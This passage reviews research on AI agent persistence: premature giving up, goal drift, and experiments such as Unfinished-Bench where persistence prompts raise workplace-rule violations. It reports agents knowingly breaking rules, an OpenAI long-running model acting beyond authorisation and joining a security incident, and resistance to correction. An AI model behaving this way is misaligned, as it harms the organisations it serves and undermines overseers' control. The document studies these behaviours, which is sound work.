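In 82.9% of DeepSeek's runs and 49.4% of MiMo's, the model wrote in at least one summary that a milestone was impossible. After restarting from one of these summaries, DeepSeek stopped again after 66 turns on average, compared with 116 after other summaries. For MiMo, the figures were 81 and 109.

After judging a milestone impossible, DeepSeek went on to reach it in 10.6% of cases, compared with 21.8% for the same milestones in runs without such a judgment. MiMo's rates were 13.7% and 28.7%. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because Kang and colleagues counted only later successes in the first group but successes at any time in the second. A run that was going badly could also have led to both the judgment and the failure. The 61 cases in which a model reached a milestone after calling it impossible are better evidence that some judgments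 were premature.

Kang and colleagues also tested whether the wording of the summaries mattered. They told DeepSeek to record such judgments as unproven. Separately, they had it summarise and restart whenever it stopped repeatedly. The table gives its mean score on the 21 easier tasks.

| | Restart only when the history is nearly full | Also restart after repeated stops |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary summaries | 5.95 | 6.14 |
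| Impossibility recorded as unproven | 5.32 | 6.65 |

The new wording helped only with the extra restarts. Without them, the score was lower than with ordinary summaries. These differences are small compared with the variation between tasks, and the combined method lost its advantage when the harness allowed only a much shorter history. So there is little evidence that writing "impossible" in a summary causes an agent to give up.

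### A push, extra computation or a fresh start

A continuation prompt urges the agent to work, as an examiner urges a patient who won't act unprompted. It also gives the agent more computation. In this experiment, the message also included a reminder that budget remained and a request to aim for the highest result "still reachable", which suggests that more is possible. The summaries also gave the model a shorter history to work from.

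Kang and colleagues' data allow a rough comparison between pushing an agent to continue after it stops and starting new runs. For each task, they pooled the milestones from three runs. On the 21 easier tasks, three DeepSeek runs that ended at the first stop together reached 25.3% of the milestones, or about 4.0 out of 16, while a single continued run averaged 5.95. For MiMo, the figures were about 5.2 and 6.4. One continued run therefore reached more milestones than three short runs combined. However, the three short DeepSeek runs cost about $0.63 in total, while the continued run cost $3.36. A fair test would spend the same amount on both approaches.

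The content of the message needs a control too, because even an apparently irrelevant sentence can change an agent's performance. Nabi, Ul Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?*, had Qwen3-Coder-30B repair short Python programs. After each failed attempt, the harness reported how many tests had passed, and the model tried again until it ran out of turns or tokens. The main experiment used 136 tasks, with four runs of each task in every condition:

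| Condition | Runs that solved the task | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|
| Token cap, nothing added to the instructions | 53.5% | 630 |
| Token cap, unrelated sentence added | 60.7% | 602 |
| Token cap, sentence stating the cap | 57.9% | 609 |
| No cap below 40,000 tokens | 73.5% | 10,088 |

The unrelated sentence, which described the task as one of a batch of automated evaluations, raised the success rate by 7.2 percentage points without increasing token use. It may not have been entirely neutral, since a model might work differently when told it is being evaluated. A tester who had compared the budget sentence only with no sentence would have attributed a 4.4-point gain to the budget information.

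A continuation experiment could use a similar placebo. When agents stop, the harness would send some a request to continue and others a neutral message, such as a notice that it had saved a log entry. Both messages give the agent another turn, so if agents resumed work equally often after either, the request would have had no effect beyond providing that turn.

### Coding and research agents

In the uncapped condition of Nabi and colleagues' experiment, more attempts raised the success rate by 20 points, which partly parallels the security study. But the harness in that experiment kept prompting for another attempt, so the result shows how much a tight budget can hide a system's capability, not how often a coding agent gives up too soon.

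Continuing may also be riskier for coding agents. In the security benchmark, an agent keeps credit for each milestone it reaches, so extra work cannot lower its score. Coding benchmarks usually grade the final program, so telling an agent to continue after it has solved the problem could lower its score. *Termination Lag* (2026), which is about agents that solve a problem early but stop late, cites work by Kim and colleagues showing that later edits can destroy a correct fix.

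The evidence for research agents is observational. *AGON* (Sun, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that runs many research projects in parallel. The paper reports that when a first experiment gave a negative result, the system tended to conclude that the idea was infeasible and stop. It calls this a failure of motivation, and contrasts the system with a cat that tried for 20 days to open a locked food container.

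Their own explanation is that human researchers persist because they know that first experiments usually fail, often because of a bug, and the system lacks this knowledge. If so, the agent stops because it misjudges its chances, and telling it how often first experiments fail might work as well as urging it to continue. They did not test either remedy against a control or report how often the problem occurred.

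### When is it rational to stop?

An agent should become less willing to continue as its failures accumulate, because each failure makes it more likely that the task has no solution. Suppose an agent gives a task a 50% chance of being solvable, and each attempt at a solvable task succeeds 20% of the time. After n failures, the chance that the next attempt succeeds is

P = 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.8ⁿ / (0.5 × 0.8ⁿ + 0.5)

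The chance that the next attempt succeeds is 10% at the start, 4.9% after five failures and 1.9% after ten. If an attempt costs 3% of what success is worth, the agent should stop after eight failures. An agent that initially thinks the task has only a 20% chance of being solvable should stop after two. The two agents are equally skilled at each attempt and value success equally, but the second is more pessimistic. A tester who counted attempts would wrongly conclude that it had less drive.

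*Knowing When to Stop* (2026) judges coding agents by the evidence they have when they stop. An agent is over-persistent if it keeps making fruitless calls after it has enough evidence that an obstacle is permanent. It hands off prematurely if it stops before it has that evidence, or if it abandons a fault it could have repaired. This lets a tester judge the decision to stop separately from the final score.

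Some agents hardly use evidence that their search is failing. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) tests agents that search for information in a source that keeps returning useless results. None of them became noticeably more likely to stop as these results piled up. Agents that knew their budget typically answered on their last action, whether they had eight or 16. The larger budget roughly doubled their calls to the failing source without improving their success. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B stopped in response to the evidence only when the harness disabled the source after the agent had judged five results useless. Working until the budget runs out is therefore weak evidence of commitment to a goal.

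An agent may also abandon an attempt while still pursuing the goal. *Continue or Restart?* (2026) points out that restarting makes sense only if a new attempt is more likely than the current one to succeed within the remaining budget. If the current attempt has a 20% chance and a new one would have 35%, an agent committed to the goal should start again. The agent would look less persistent than it is if the record showed only that it gave up its first approach.

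### Holding on too long

In the net-filling game from *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, researchers can calculate the best time to give up. In each of 300 rounds, players choose between offers of crab, octopus and fish. A net holds 33 units of a single kind, and switching to another kind empties it. The offers drift over time and sometimes jump.

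Suppose a net holds 20 crabs, and the current offers are two crabs or eight fish. If the offers stay the same, finishing the crabs takes seven more rounds and starting again with fish takes five, so the player should switch. With 28 crabs in the net, finishing takes only three rounds and the player should stay.

The researchers calculated an indifference point, the advantage of switching at which a player is equally likely to switch or stay. An optimal player has an indifference point of 0. A player with a positive value stays too long, and one with a negative value switches too soon.

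| | Indifference point | Nets filled | Best alternative chosen when switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3.17 | 38.6 | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.49 | 39.0 | 97% |
| Qwen3 32B | 2.67 | 34.1 | 90% |
| GPT-5 | 4.55 | 36.7 | 94% |
| Centaur | −1.68 | 20.1 | 82% |

The fifth model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, switched in only ten of its 40 runs, and only once in each, so it has no measurable indifference point. Centaur, a model trained on data from psychology experiments, often failed to name a valid option, so its early switching may be erratic behaviour rather than a low commitment to its goals. Gemini may have behaved similarly to people because the human data were public and could have been in its training data.

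The indifference point comes closer to measuring persistence than the number of filled nets does, because it compares a player's choice with the value of the alternatives. But it still depends on skill, since a player that never works out what it would gain by switching will wait too long to switch, even if its only goal is to fill nets.

### Less reasoning on harder puzzles

A dispute in 2025 raised a similar question about how long models reason. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple gave reasoning models puzzles of increasing difficulty, including the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another. The models at first reasoned longer as the puzzles got harder. On the hardest puzzles, they reasoned less, although they had tokens left, and their accuracy fell to zero.

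Critics, including Alex Lawsen, blamed the test. A tower of 15 disks takes at least 32,767 moves (2ⁿ − 1 for n disks), more than a model could list within its output limit. Models could still write a short program to generate the moves. Some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution, yet the scoring treated every answer to them as a failure.

The output limit is a weaker explanation for failures on smaller towers. Ten disks take 1,023 moves, which would have fit within the limit, but the models had largely failed by that size. They may have lacked the skill to keep track of so many moves, or they may have stopped reasoning because further reasoning seemed unlikely to help.

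The experiment is weak evidence about current models, which can handle more tokens and can often run programs. Both models in Kang and colleagues' study, for example, can take in a million tokens. But a tester who sees a model reason less on a harder problem still has to check that the problem has a solution and that the answer fits within the token limit.

### Trying again and repeating

Persistence after a setback means continuing towards the goal, which usually requires trying something different. Some agents instead repeat the command that failed. *Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) studied this in six small models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training).

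When a command fails, the usual harness adds the command and its error message to the history. Gumaan measured how likely each model was to produce the failed command before and after this addition. In simulated office tasks, the command's share of the probability among four candidates rose from 6% to 54% on average. A model that always picked the most likely next token would have produced the exact command in 19% of cases after the addition and in none before it.

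To find out why, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement that the command had run. This splits the change in the log-probability of the failed command into two parts:

total change = effect of the command's presence + effect of the error message

For the largest model, the total was 13.9, of which 11.7 came from the presence of the command and 2.2 from the error message. Across all the tests, the command's presence accounted for 83% of the effect. In a second set of tests, on program repair, the error messages made repetition slightly less likely, so the models could make some use of them, but the tendency to copy was much stronger.

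The effects of three attempted remedies fit this explanation. Replacing the failed command with a description of what had gone wrong removed 76% of the effect, while an instruction not to repeat the command did not help. Deleting the failed attempt made exact repetition 2.6 times as common, because it restored the history that had led to the mistake.

Larger models copied less than smaller ones from the same family, but Gumaan warns against extrapolating the trend to models far larger than those tested. Testers can still use the experiment as a control for any model. If describing the failure in other words stops the agent from repeating a command, the repetition came from copying and should not count as persistence. A tester could also count only attempts that differ from earlier ones, although repeating an identical attempt is sometimes sensible, such as when a server is busy.

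### Keeping the same goal

An agent can also keep working but gradually shift to a different goal. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested for this goal drift in a simulated investment firm. An agent managed the firm's shares with the goal of either maximising profit or minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. It then received emails and news articles that favoured the other goal but contained no instruction to switch to it. For example, a pension fund might complain about poor returns.

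The drift score compares the agent with itself under no pressure:

drift = share of budget invested for the goal without pressure − share with pressure

If the agent invests 80% of its budget in line with the goal without pressure and 60% under pressure, the score is 0.2. If the share rises under pressure, the score is 0.

Arike and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. All four drifted when the instructions simply stated the goal. Scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents told to maximise profit, and from 0.25 to 0.37 for agents told to minimise emissions. The difference may reflect values the models acquired in training, or the emails arguing for one goal may have been more persuasive than those arguing for the other. The models drifted much less when much firmer instructions described the goal as the agent's "one and only" goal.

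In a harder test, the agent had to pursue profit first, as a means of cutting emissions later, and then switch to emissions once the fund reached a certain size. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps of pursuing profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still bought the right shares after 64 steps and more than 90,000 tokens. Across the models, agents were more likely to leave the old shares unsold than to buy the wrong new ones.

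### Inheriting another agent's drift

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the experiment with newer models, including GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. They used a slightly different score, which can return to 0 if an agent recovers:

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (amount invested for the goal − amount invested against it) / total budget

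All the newer models kept almost perfectly to the profit goal for 30 steps under pressure, while GPT-4o mini drifted. The researchers then had each newer model continue for ten steps from the record of a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued to drift. Models that reasoned before answering did better, but only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the original goal.

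When models took over a longer run in which the goal had changed partway through, only GPT-5.1 consistently recovered within ten steps. Most of the others identified the correct goal and invested new money accordingly, but left the old shares unsold. Some of these failures may have come from misunderstanding the budget. In the simpler takeover test, GPT-5-mini recovered consistently only when the instructions made clear that the budget included shares the fund already held.

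In another test, Menon and colleagues changed the goal in the original instructions from profit to emissions after 15 steps, without announcing the change. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept pursuing profit, while the GPT and Gemini models switched at once. The reasoning version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually switched too. Sticking to the earlier goal looks more like habit than commitment, because the behaviour did not change when the goal did.

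Inherited drift also depended on the setting. In a simulated emergency room, where agents had to put insured patients first despite pressure to treat the sickest first, most of the models recovered after taking over from GPT-4o mini. Sorting a queue requires fewer decisions than managing shares, so the assigned goal may have been easier to follow.

### Measuring time to failure

A drift score at the end of a run does not show when the agent went wrong. Survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live after treatment, is a way to measure this. Its basic quantity is the hazard, the share of runs still on track at a given step that fail at that step. If hₜ is the hazard at step t, the share of runs that survive n steps is

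S(n) = (1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × … × (1 − hₙ)

Suppose one agent fails at the first step in 40% of runs and never fails after that, while another has a 2.5% chance of failing at each step it reaches. Both complete about 60% of 20-step tasks. On 40-step tasks, the first would still complete 60%, but the second would complete only about 36%.

*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) used this method on a version of the marshmallow test, in which children can eat one treat now or wait for two. At each of 20 steps, an agent could claim one point and end the run, or wait. Waiting until the end earned two points. Across 84,540 runs with eight mostly older models, agents claimed early in 14,025, or about one in six.

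Waiting takes almost no skill, so differences in capability matter little in this task. But some agents were told to play a child or to crave the treat, and an agent that claimed early might simply have been playing its role well. The agents' written reasons followed their roles. Impulse or craving accounted for 54% of the reasons given by agents playing a child, while agents playing an older person mostly weighed pros and cons. Reasons that mentioned fatigue became more common late in the run, but this pattern in the text is not evidence that a model was tired.

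Survival analysis also handles runs that the harness cuts off. Such a run counts as surviving up to the cut-off, then leaves the calculation without counting as a failure. For ordinary tasks, the tester has to treat success separately, because a skilled agent may finish after three steps and have little chance to give up. The comparison with a less skilled agent would be fairer if the tester calculated the hazard of stopping after each failed attempt rather than at each step.

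### Has the agent forgotten the goal or dropped it?

An agent may drift because it makes poor use of a long history, which is a lack of capability, or because its commitment to the goal is weak. Arike and colleagues tried to find out with three changes to the history:

- They replaced the first phase of the run with a single repeated token, keeping the length the same. In most cases, drift fell sharply, so length alone does not explain it.
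- They replaced the agent's earlier responses with random text. Drift rose with the number of such responses, which suggests that agents copy the pattern of their past behaviour. However, most of the correlations with the original drift scores were not statistically significant.
- They had GPT-4o mini continue from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's history and the reverse. GPT-4o mini drifted less than after its own history, and Claude more, but most of these differences were not significant either.

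The first change does not rule out poor use of context. A real history contains many steps towards a different goal, which an agent could confuse with its instructions, and a long stretch of repeated tokens contains nothing like that. Asking the agent to state its goal is a more direct check. Arike and colleagues found that models with higher drift scores more often stated the wrong goal at the end, which could mean that they had lost track of the right one or adopted another. Many of Menon and colleagues' agents identified the right goal and still failed to act on it fully, so forgetting cannot be the whole explanation for their failures.

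The following controls would separate the two explanations better:

| Control | Poor use of long context predicts | Weak commitment predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Start a new session with the same shares and the same pressure | Drift disappears | Drift remains |
| Keep the long history but remove the emails and articles | Drift remains | Drift mostly disappears |
| Check whether the agent still follows a neutral instruction of the same age, such as a format for its reports | The agent forgets that too | The agent still follows it |
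| Restate the goal just before a decision, without urging | Drift shrinks | Drift changes little |

The restated goal should be compared with a control text of the same length that doesn't state the goal, since any added sentence may have an effect. The new session should include a short factual account of what the fund owns and why, so the agent keeps the information it needs.

An agent that drifts because it copies its past behaviour would do well in the new session, as would one that handles long context badly. But the copying agent would also remember the format for its reports and might correctly state its goal. A direct test for copying is to replace the drifting history with an equally long one in which another agent followed the goal. If the drift disappeared, the agent could use a long history and was willing to pursue the goal, but had been copying its earlier drift.

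## What changes when only persistence is raised?

Telling an agent to continue can bring out unused capability, but it can also lead the agent to take actions it would not otherwise have taken. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) measured this risk by running the same models on the same tasks with and without instructions to persist.

### Jobs that agents cannot finish within the rules

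The benchmark simulates seven organisations, including a payments company, a health system and a university. Each has a staff directory, internal documents, chat and work tools. A user gives the agent an everyday job and leaves. In each of 97 scenarios, the agent can fully complete the job only by breaking a workplace rule that the user has no authority to waive. For example, the job may be to pay out a research grant when the payment needs two signatures and has only one. Waiting doesn't help, because the approvers are unavailable until the run ends. An agent that follows the rule does what it can, stops and reports back.

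Each scenario has three versions. In the first, the rule appears in an internal document that the task points to. In the second, it appears in the user's instruction. The third has no rule and permits the action, which shows whether the agent will do the job at all.

Lee and colleagues ran 12 open models, whose weights anyone can download, on matched pairs of runs. The two runs in a pair had the same model, task and tools, but only one had persistence, which the researchers added in three ways:

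- They kept the harness's standard instructions to work until the task is complete, and removed them from the other run.
- They added a sentence to the user's request that told the agent to see the task through and not leave it unfinished.
- Whenever the agent stopped short of the goal, the harness told it to reread the request and keep going, up to six times.

The study included 13,968 runs, counting the no-rule runs and a further control. A program checked the tool logs and the final state of the server to determine whether the agent had broken the rule, so the score did not depend on the agent's own account of its actions.

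| Where the rule appears | Violations without persistence | Violations with persistence |
|---|---|---|
| Internal document | 32.2% | 43.6% |
| User's instruction | 4.7% | 8.5% |

Violations rose in 21 of the 24 combinations of model and rule position, and the rise was statistically significant in 14. The averages combine two distinct groups of models. Six models broke document rules in at least half of their runs even without persistence, and their average rate rose from 61% to 80%. The other six rarely broke them, and their average roughly doubled, from 3.4% to 7.1%. Persistence therefore added far more violations among the models that already broke rules often.

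Few of the agents that broke a document rule had missed it. In 98.3% of the document-rule violations with persistence, a tool had displayed the rule before the agent first used a work tool. Lee and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5.5 label a sample of runs, and in 87 of the sample's 98 document-rule violations, the agent had written the rule down before acting.

### An instruction to go on or just another turn?

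A continuation prompt gives an agent extra turns, and each one is another chance to break the rule. If an agent had a 5% chance of breaking it on each turn, six extra turns would raise its chance of breaking it at least once from 5% to about 30% (1 − 0.95⁷), even if the agent had become no more persistent.

Lee and colleagues tested this explanation with a placebo. In a separate set of runs, the harness responded to each stop with only a neutral line saying that the message was automatic and did not come from the user. The violation rate differed significantly from the rate without persistence in only one of 24 combinations, which could be chance. In that combination, gpt-oss-120b with document rules, the rate rose from 62.9% to 75.3%. Agents also did little extra work with the placebo, making a median of 24 tool calls, compared with 22 without persistence and 41 with persistence.

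The opening instructions mattered as much as the continuation prompts. In 439 pairs, the agent broke the rule only in the run with persistence, and in half of these it did so before any continuation prompt. This split is approximate because each model ran each task only once per condition and its behaviour varies by chance. The published rates imply that in about 83 other pairs, the agent broke the rule only in the run *without* persistence. The net increase was therefore about 356 violations, and some of the 439 violations were probably not caused by the instructions.

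### What the comparison isolates

Both runs in a pair used the same model, so greater skill cannot explain the increase in violations. But the instructions may have affected other things besides the agent's readiness to continue.

Telling an agent not to leave a job unfinished also suggests how much the user cares about finishing. The agent may then give the goal more weight against the rule, much as a prompt saying that effort is pointless may change the goal instead of the drive. In the labelled sample, the agents' written reasons for breaking the rule mentioned the opening sentence in 42% of cases and a continuation prompt in 37%. Only 4 of the 91 agents whose run included a continuation prompt took it as permission from the user. These written reasons do not prove what caused the behaviour, but they are consistent with the agents following an instruction to finish.

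More activity also brings more accidents. In 37 of the 178 labelled violations, the agent took the forbidden action as a test or by mistake.

The amount of extra work does not predict the number of extra violations:

| Model | Median tool calls, without and with persistence | Document-rule violations, without and with persistence |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 14 and 23 | 64.9% and 89.7% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 15 and 30 | 66.0% and 80.9% |
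| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 31 and 56.5 | 5.7% and 14.4% |
| GLM 5.3 | 30 and 65 | 0.5% and 1.0% |

GLM 5.3 more than doubled its tool calls but broke a document rule in only two of 194 runs, up from one. Part of the extra work comes from the experiment's design, because an agent that follows the rule never reaches the goal, so it keeps receiving continuation prompts. Still, a model can evidently work much longer under pressure to finish without breaking the rule.

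The effect also varied with the type of rule. Persistence added 22.3 percentage points in scenarios where the agent could use an emergency procedure to skip an approval, but only 3.3 points in those where data had to stay inside the organisation, and the smaller increase may be due to chance. The scenarios differ in how many alternative routes they offer, and an agent that keeps trying is more likely to take one if it exists.

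### When inactivity looks like restraint

An agent that does nothing breaks no rules, and without persistence, gpt-oss-20b used no work tool in 19.1% of its runs with document rules. In the no-rule version, it took the permitted action in only 63.9% of runs, while the other models did so in 79 to 94%.

The 59.8% violation rate for gpt-oss-20b makes the model look more careful than it is, because it includes runs in which the model used no work tool. Without those runs, the rate rises to about 74%. The rate for the larger gpt-oss-120b rises only from 64.9% to about 69%, so the smaller model then has the higher rate.

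Inactivity also makes the effect of persistence harder to interpret. With persistence, gpt-oss-20b's violation rate rose to 82.0%, but some of that increase may come from runs in which the model would otherwise not have started work, rather than runs in which it would have stopped at the rule.

### The same prompt on permitted work

*Unfinished-Bench* ran the no-rule tasks only without persistence, so it measures the harm from persistence but not the benefit. *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026), a smaller study by the same team, covers both. It gave three open models a similar opening sentence and up to six continuation prompts. On three office tasks that the models could not complete within the rules, the violation rate rose from 38.9% to 68.8%. A commercial model, GPT-5.6 Luna, went from no violations in 48 runs to 13.

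The researchers then gave the three open models ten hard optimisation problems that involved no such conflict. With persistence, the models submitted a valid solution in 78.9% of runs, compared with 60.0% without it, and average solution quality rose from 0.628 to 0.780. They also made about two and a half times as many tool calls. Lee and colleagues attribute the improvement to more checking rather than a better search for solutions.

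The opening sentence contributed little to this improvement, raising quality only to 0.650. The continuation prompts produced the rest of the gain, which levelled off by the fourth prompt. In *Unfinished-Bench*, by contrast, half of the added violations occurred after the opening instructions alone. Dropping those instructions and limiting the number of prompts might therefore keep most of the benefit with fewer violations. Neither study tested that combination, and their tasks differed.

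### Teaching a model to persist

An agent told to persist has that instruction in its context and can weigh it against a rule, whereas a model that has learned to persist may do so without being told. Lee and colleagues do not claim that the two are the same, and they did not test models trained for long runs.

In *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training*, Dang, Just and Jia (2026) changed persistence through training. They taught copies of one small model, Qwen3-8B, to imitate a stronger model's work in a computer terminal. Every copy learned from the same 59,407 examples, but with the examples cut off at a different length. A short cut-off removes the later stages, in which the stronger model often recovers from its mistakes. The copies then attempted each Terminal-Bench task eight times.

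| Tokens kept per example | About 4,000 | About 8,000 | About 12,000 | About 16,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts | 78 | 97 | 111 | 110 |
| Successes after an error | 61 | 72 | 82 | 83 |
| Tasks solved at least once | 24 | 25 | 29 | 26 |

Dang and colleagues describe a shift, as persistence increases, from stopping too early to recovering usefully and then to persisting too long. On a task that requires repairing a failed software build, successes rose from two of eight attempts with the shortest examples to seven of eight with the longest. But increasing the length from 12,000 to 16,000 tokens made successful runs longer, from an average of 10.8 rounds of interaction to 12.7, without raising the number of successes. In some failed runs, the agent broke a working program while correcting a minor formatting problem.

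This experiment does not separate persistence from capability. Longer examples teach a model how to diagnose errors as well as to keep going after them, and the researchers did not measure capability apart from success on the tasks. One could test this by prompting the model trained on the shortest examples to continue each time it stopped. If it then did as well as the other models, the longer examples had mainly made those models more persistent. If it kept working but still failed, the longer examples had taught the other models skills.

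*KARL* (2026) comes closer to measuring capability separately. It used reinforcement learning to train a model to answer questions by searching documents, and compared the model's results over 16 attempts at each question before and after training. The trained model correctly answered, at least once, 37.2% of the questions the original model had never answered correctly. Some of these gains could be luck, since a model with a 3% chance per attempt has about a 39% chance of succeeding at least once in 16. But the trained model also became more reliable on questions the original had answered correctly only some of the time.

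The model's runs became shorter even though its capability grew. On questions that the original model had always answered correctly, the average run fell from 51.1 steps to 36.3. On 87 questions for which every version found all the necessary documents, accuracy rose from 53% to 71% while the average number of searches fell from 91 to 32. The original model had made most of its searches after it already had those documents. Training therefore probably improved the model's judgement about when to stop, rather than reducing its drive.

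Neither project was meant to change persistence alone, but the design of *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) could be adapted to do so. Its tests cover giving up on hard problems, and its control is accuracy on 200 factual questions, which the training should not affect. However, the tests measure the probability a model assigns to different replies, so they do not show how long an agent would keep working.

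### OpenAI's long-running models

Models built for long tasks offer more realistic evidence but a less controlled comparison. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model designed to work by itself for very long periods. The model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, an open problem about how many pairs among a set of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Mathematicians had long believed that arrangements based on a square grid were essentially the best possible. According to OpenAI, the model found an infinite family of better ones, and outside mathematicians checked the proof.

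Earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction in their environment. This one often kept trying, including in ways that OpenAI had not authorised. OpenAI paused internal access to the model, trained it further and added monitoring of whole runs before restoring limited access.

A highly persistent internal research model, comparable in scale to the released GPT-5.6 Sol, was central to a serious security incident in July 2026.

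These cases make it plausible that training for persistence can produce both valuable work and unwanted actions. They are weaker evidence than runs of one model that differ only in persistence, because other things differed too. OpenAI calls the model in the July incident "highly capable" and says its training also aimed to improve collaboration between agents. Some of that training rewarded out-of-bounds behaviour. Agents were more likely to take part in the incident when their tasks were harder and when they reasoned for longer, but harder tasks also tend to require more reasoning.

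The mathematical result has the same limitation, since OpenAI did not report whether an equally skilled but less persistent model would have found the proof.

Some of the unwanted behaviour may come from a lack of capability. OpenAI found that its models remembered instructions less well over long runs, and that training the long-running model to remember them kept it within bounds for longer. As with goal drift, a model that forgets a restriction can take the same action as one that ignores it.

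### How much persistence is worth having?

An agent with too little persistence may not use all of its capability. In *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a test of coding agents on long projects, only 12% of failed steps ended within five minutes of the time limit. For six of the models, the median failed step left 77 to 93 minutes unused. Agents typically stopped once their own tests or the public ones passed. Using the remaining time would have helped only if they had also noticed that their work was wrong.

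Too much persistence can waste resources, as with the agents that kept querying a useless source until their budget ran out. It can also threaten human control. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) argues that an agent that gives up at the first setback is useless for long projects, but that extreme persistence leads an agent to resist correction. It proposes building agents that treat human intervention as part of the goal instead of an obstacle to it.

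A more direct way to limit persistence is to tell agents when to quit. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 12 models on 144 simulated tasks that had ambiguous instructions and risky tools. Agents were told to quit if they could not rule out harm or needed more information. Another model rated the results for safety and helpfulness on scales from 0 to 3. On average, the instructions to quit raised safety by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03. Claude 4 Sonnet quit 72% of the tasks, and its safety score more than doubled.

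Telling agents only that they could quit raised safety by 0.17, so much of the larger gain may come from the emphasis on safety rather than from lower persistence in general. The small loss of helpfulness is hard to generalise from, because average helpfulness was only about 1 out of 3 to begin with and the tasks were designed to go wrong. On ordinary work, an agent that quit this readily could be much less useful.

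The best amount of persistence depends on how often tasks conflict with a rule. In the smaller study by Lee and colleagues, persistence added 18.9 valid solutions per 100 permitted tasks and 29.9 violations per 100 tasks with a conflict. If these rates held elsewhere and 1% of tasks contained a conflict, persistence would produce about 63 extra solutions for each extra violation. If 10% did, it would produce about six. Whether six solutions are worth one violation depends on how serious the violation is, which could range from a late report to a deleted legal record.

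An operator may be able to avoid that trade-off. In the same study, the researchers kept persistence on and added a scripted user who replied to the agent as it worked. When the user wrote messages such as "I trust you", the three open models broke the rules in 65.3% of runs. When the user asked the agent to justify its last action before continuing, the rate fell to 41.7%, close to the rate without added persistence. On the optimisation problems, the models did about as well with the questioning user (76.5) as with less inquisitive ones (76.0). A real user would have to keep asking such questions throughout a run, which might last for hours.

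## Can drive be found and disabled inside a model?

Instructions and training can change an agent's persistence, but they usually change other things too. Researchers with access to a model's weights can intervene more directly. They can read its internal activity, switch off parts of it or push it in a chosen direction, and then test what the model can still do. No published study appears to have changed a model's persistence this way while showing that its capability stayed the same.

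### Probing, ablation and steering

A language model processes each token in a series of layers. After each layer, it represents the token as a long list of numbers, called activations. Researchers often call each position in the list a neuron.

Probing extracts information from these numbers. Researchers record the activations while a model works on many problems, and train a small separate program, the probe, to predict something from them, such as whether the model's answer will be correct. If the probe also works on new problems, the activations contain that information, though the model may not use it.

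Ablation disables some of a model's neurons, usually by setting their outputs to zero. If the model then gets worse at a task, it probably needed those neurons. Almost any damage can make a model worse, so researchers also ablate the same number of randomly chosen neurons and compare the results.

Steering adds a fixed list of numbers v, called a direction, to the activations h:

h′ = h + α × v

To find a direction for persistence, researchers could record activations on prompts that call for trying again and on prompts that call for giving up, then subtract the second average from the first. The number α sets the steering strength, and too much steering makes a model produce nonsense. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) reports that this standard method shifts behaviour the wrong way on many inputs, so an average effect near zero can hide large effects in both directions.

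### What a double dissociation would require

Agent B solves a task 20% of the time per attempt and tries up to three times. Suppose one intervention makes it stop after a single attempt. Another leaves it trying three times but lowers its chance per attempt to 7.2%. Both reduce its score from 0.488 to 0.2, but the results differ when the test imposes three attempts:

| Agent B | Score when it decides when to stop | Score with three attempts imposed |
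|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.488 | 0.488 |
| Persistence lowered | 0.200 | 0.488 |
| Capability lowered | 0.200 | 0.200 |

As with brain damage, a convincing experiment needs both patterns, because slight damage to a model might reduce persistence first. The intervention also has to stay on while the test forces the agent to make the attempts, or the test will measure the undamaged model's capability. Random interventions of the same size should have neither effect. The agent should also stop sooner on several kinds of task, because a change on just one could come from a lost skill, such as reading error messages.

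### "Value neurons" and "dopamine neurons"

Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, describe a small set of neurons that they compare to the brain's reward system. They began by looking for neurons that carry an expectation of success:

1. Have a model solve problems, and give each final answer a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not.
2. Train a probe to predict this reward from the activations at every token. The training pushes each prediction towards the next one, and the last prediction towards the actual reward.
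3. Rank the neurons by how much weight the probe gives them, and remove the lowest-ranked ones from its input.
4. Check whether the reduced probe can still predict success before the model has written any of its answer.

The reduced probe, which used less than 1% of the neurons in a layer, worked about as well as the full one. Xu and colleagues call these neurons "value neurons".

Their dopamine neurons track prediction errors, which are changes in the expected reward. If the probe's estimate of the chance of success rises from 30% before a step to 80% after it, the prediction error is +0.5. In the first version of the paper, from February 2026, the researchers picked 50 neurons per layer that were unusually active when the model unexpectedly succeeded and unusually quiet when it unexpectedly failed. One of them, neuron 1,517 in layer 5, peaked when the model found a key step in one problem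 and dipped when it made a mistake in another. A later version of the paper uses a second probe to predict the error at each step. Averaged across layers, its predictions correlated with the measured errors at only 0.28.

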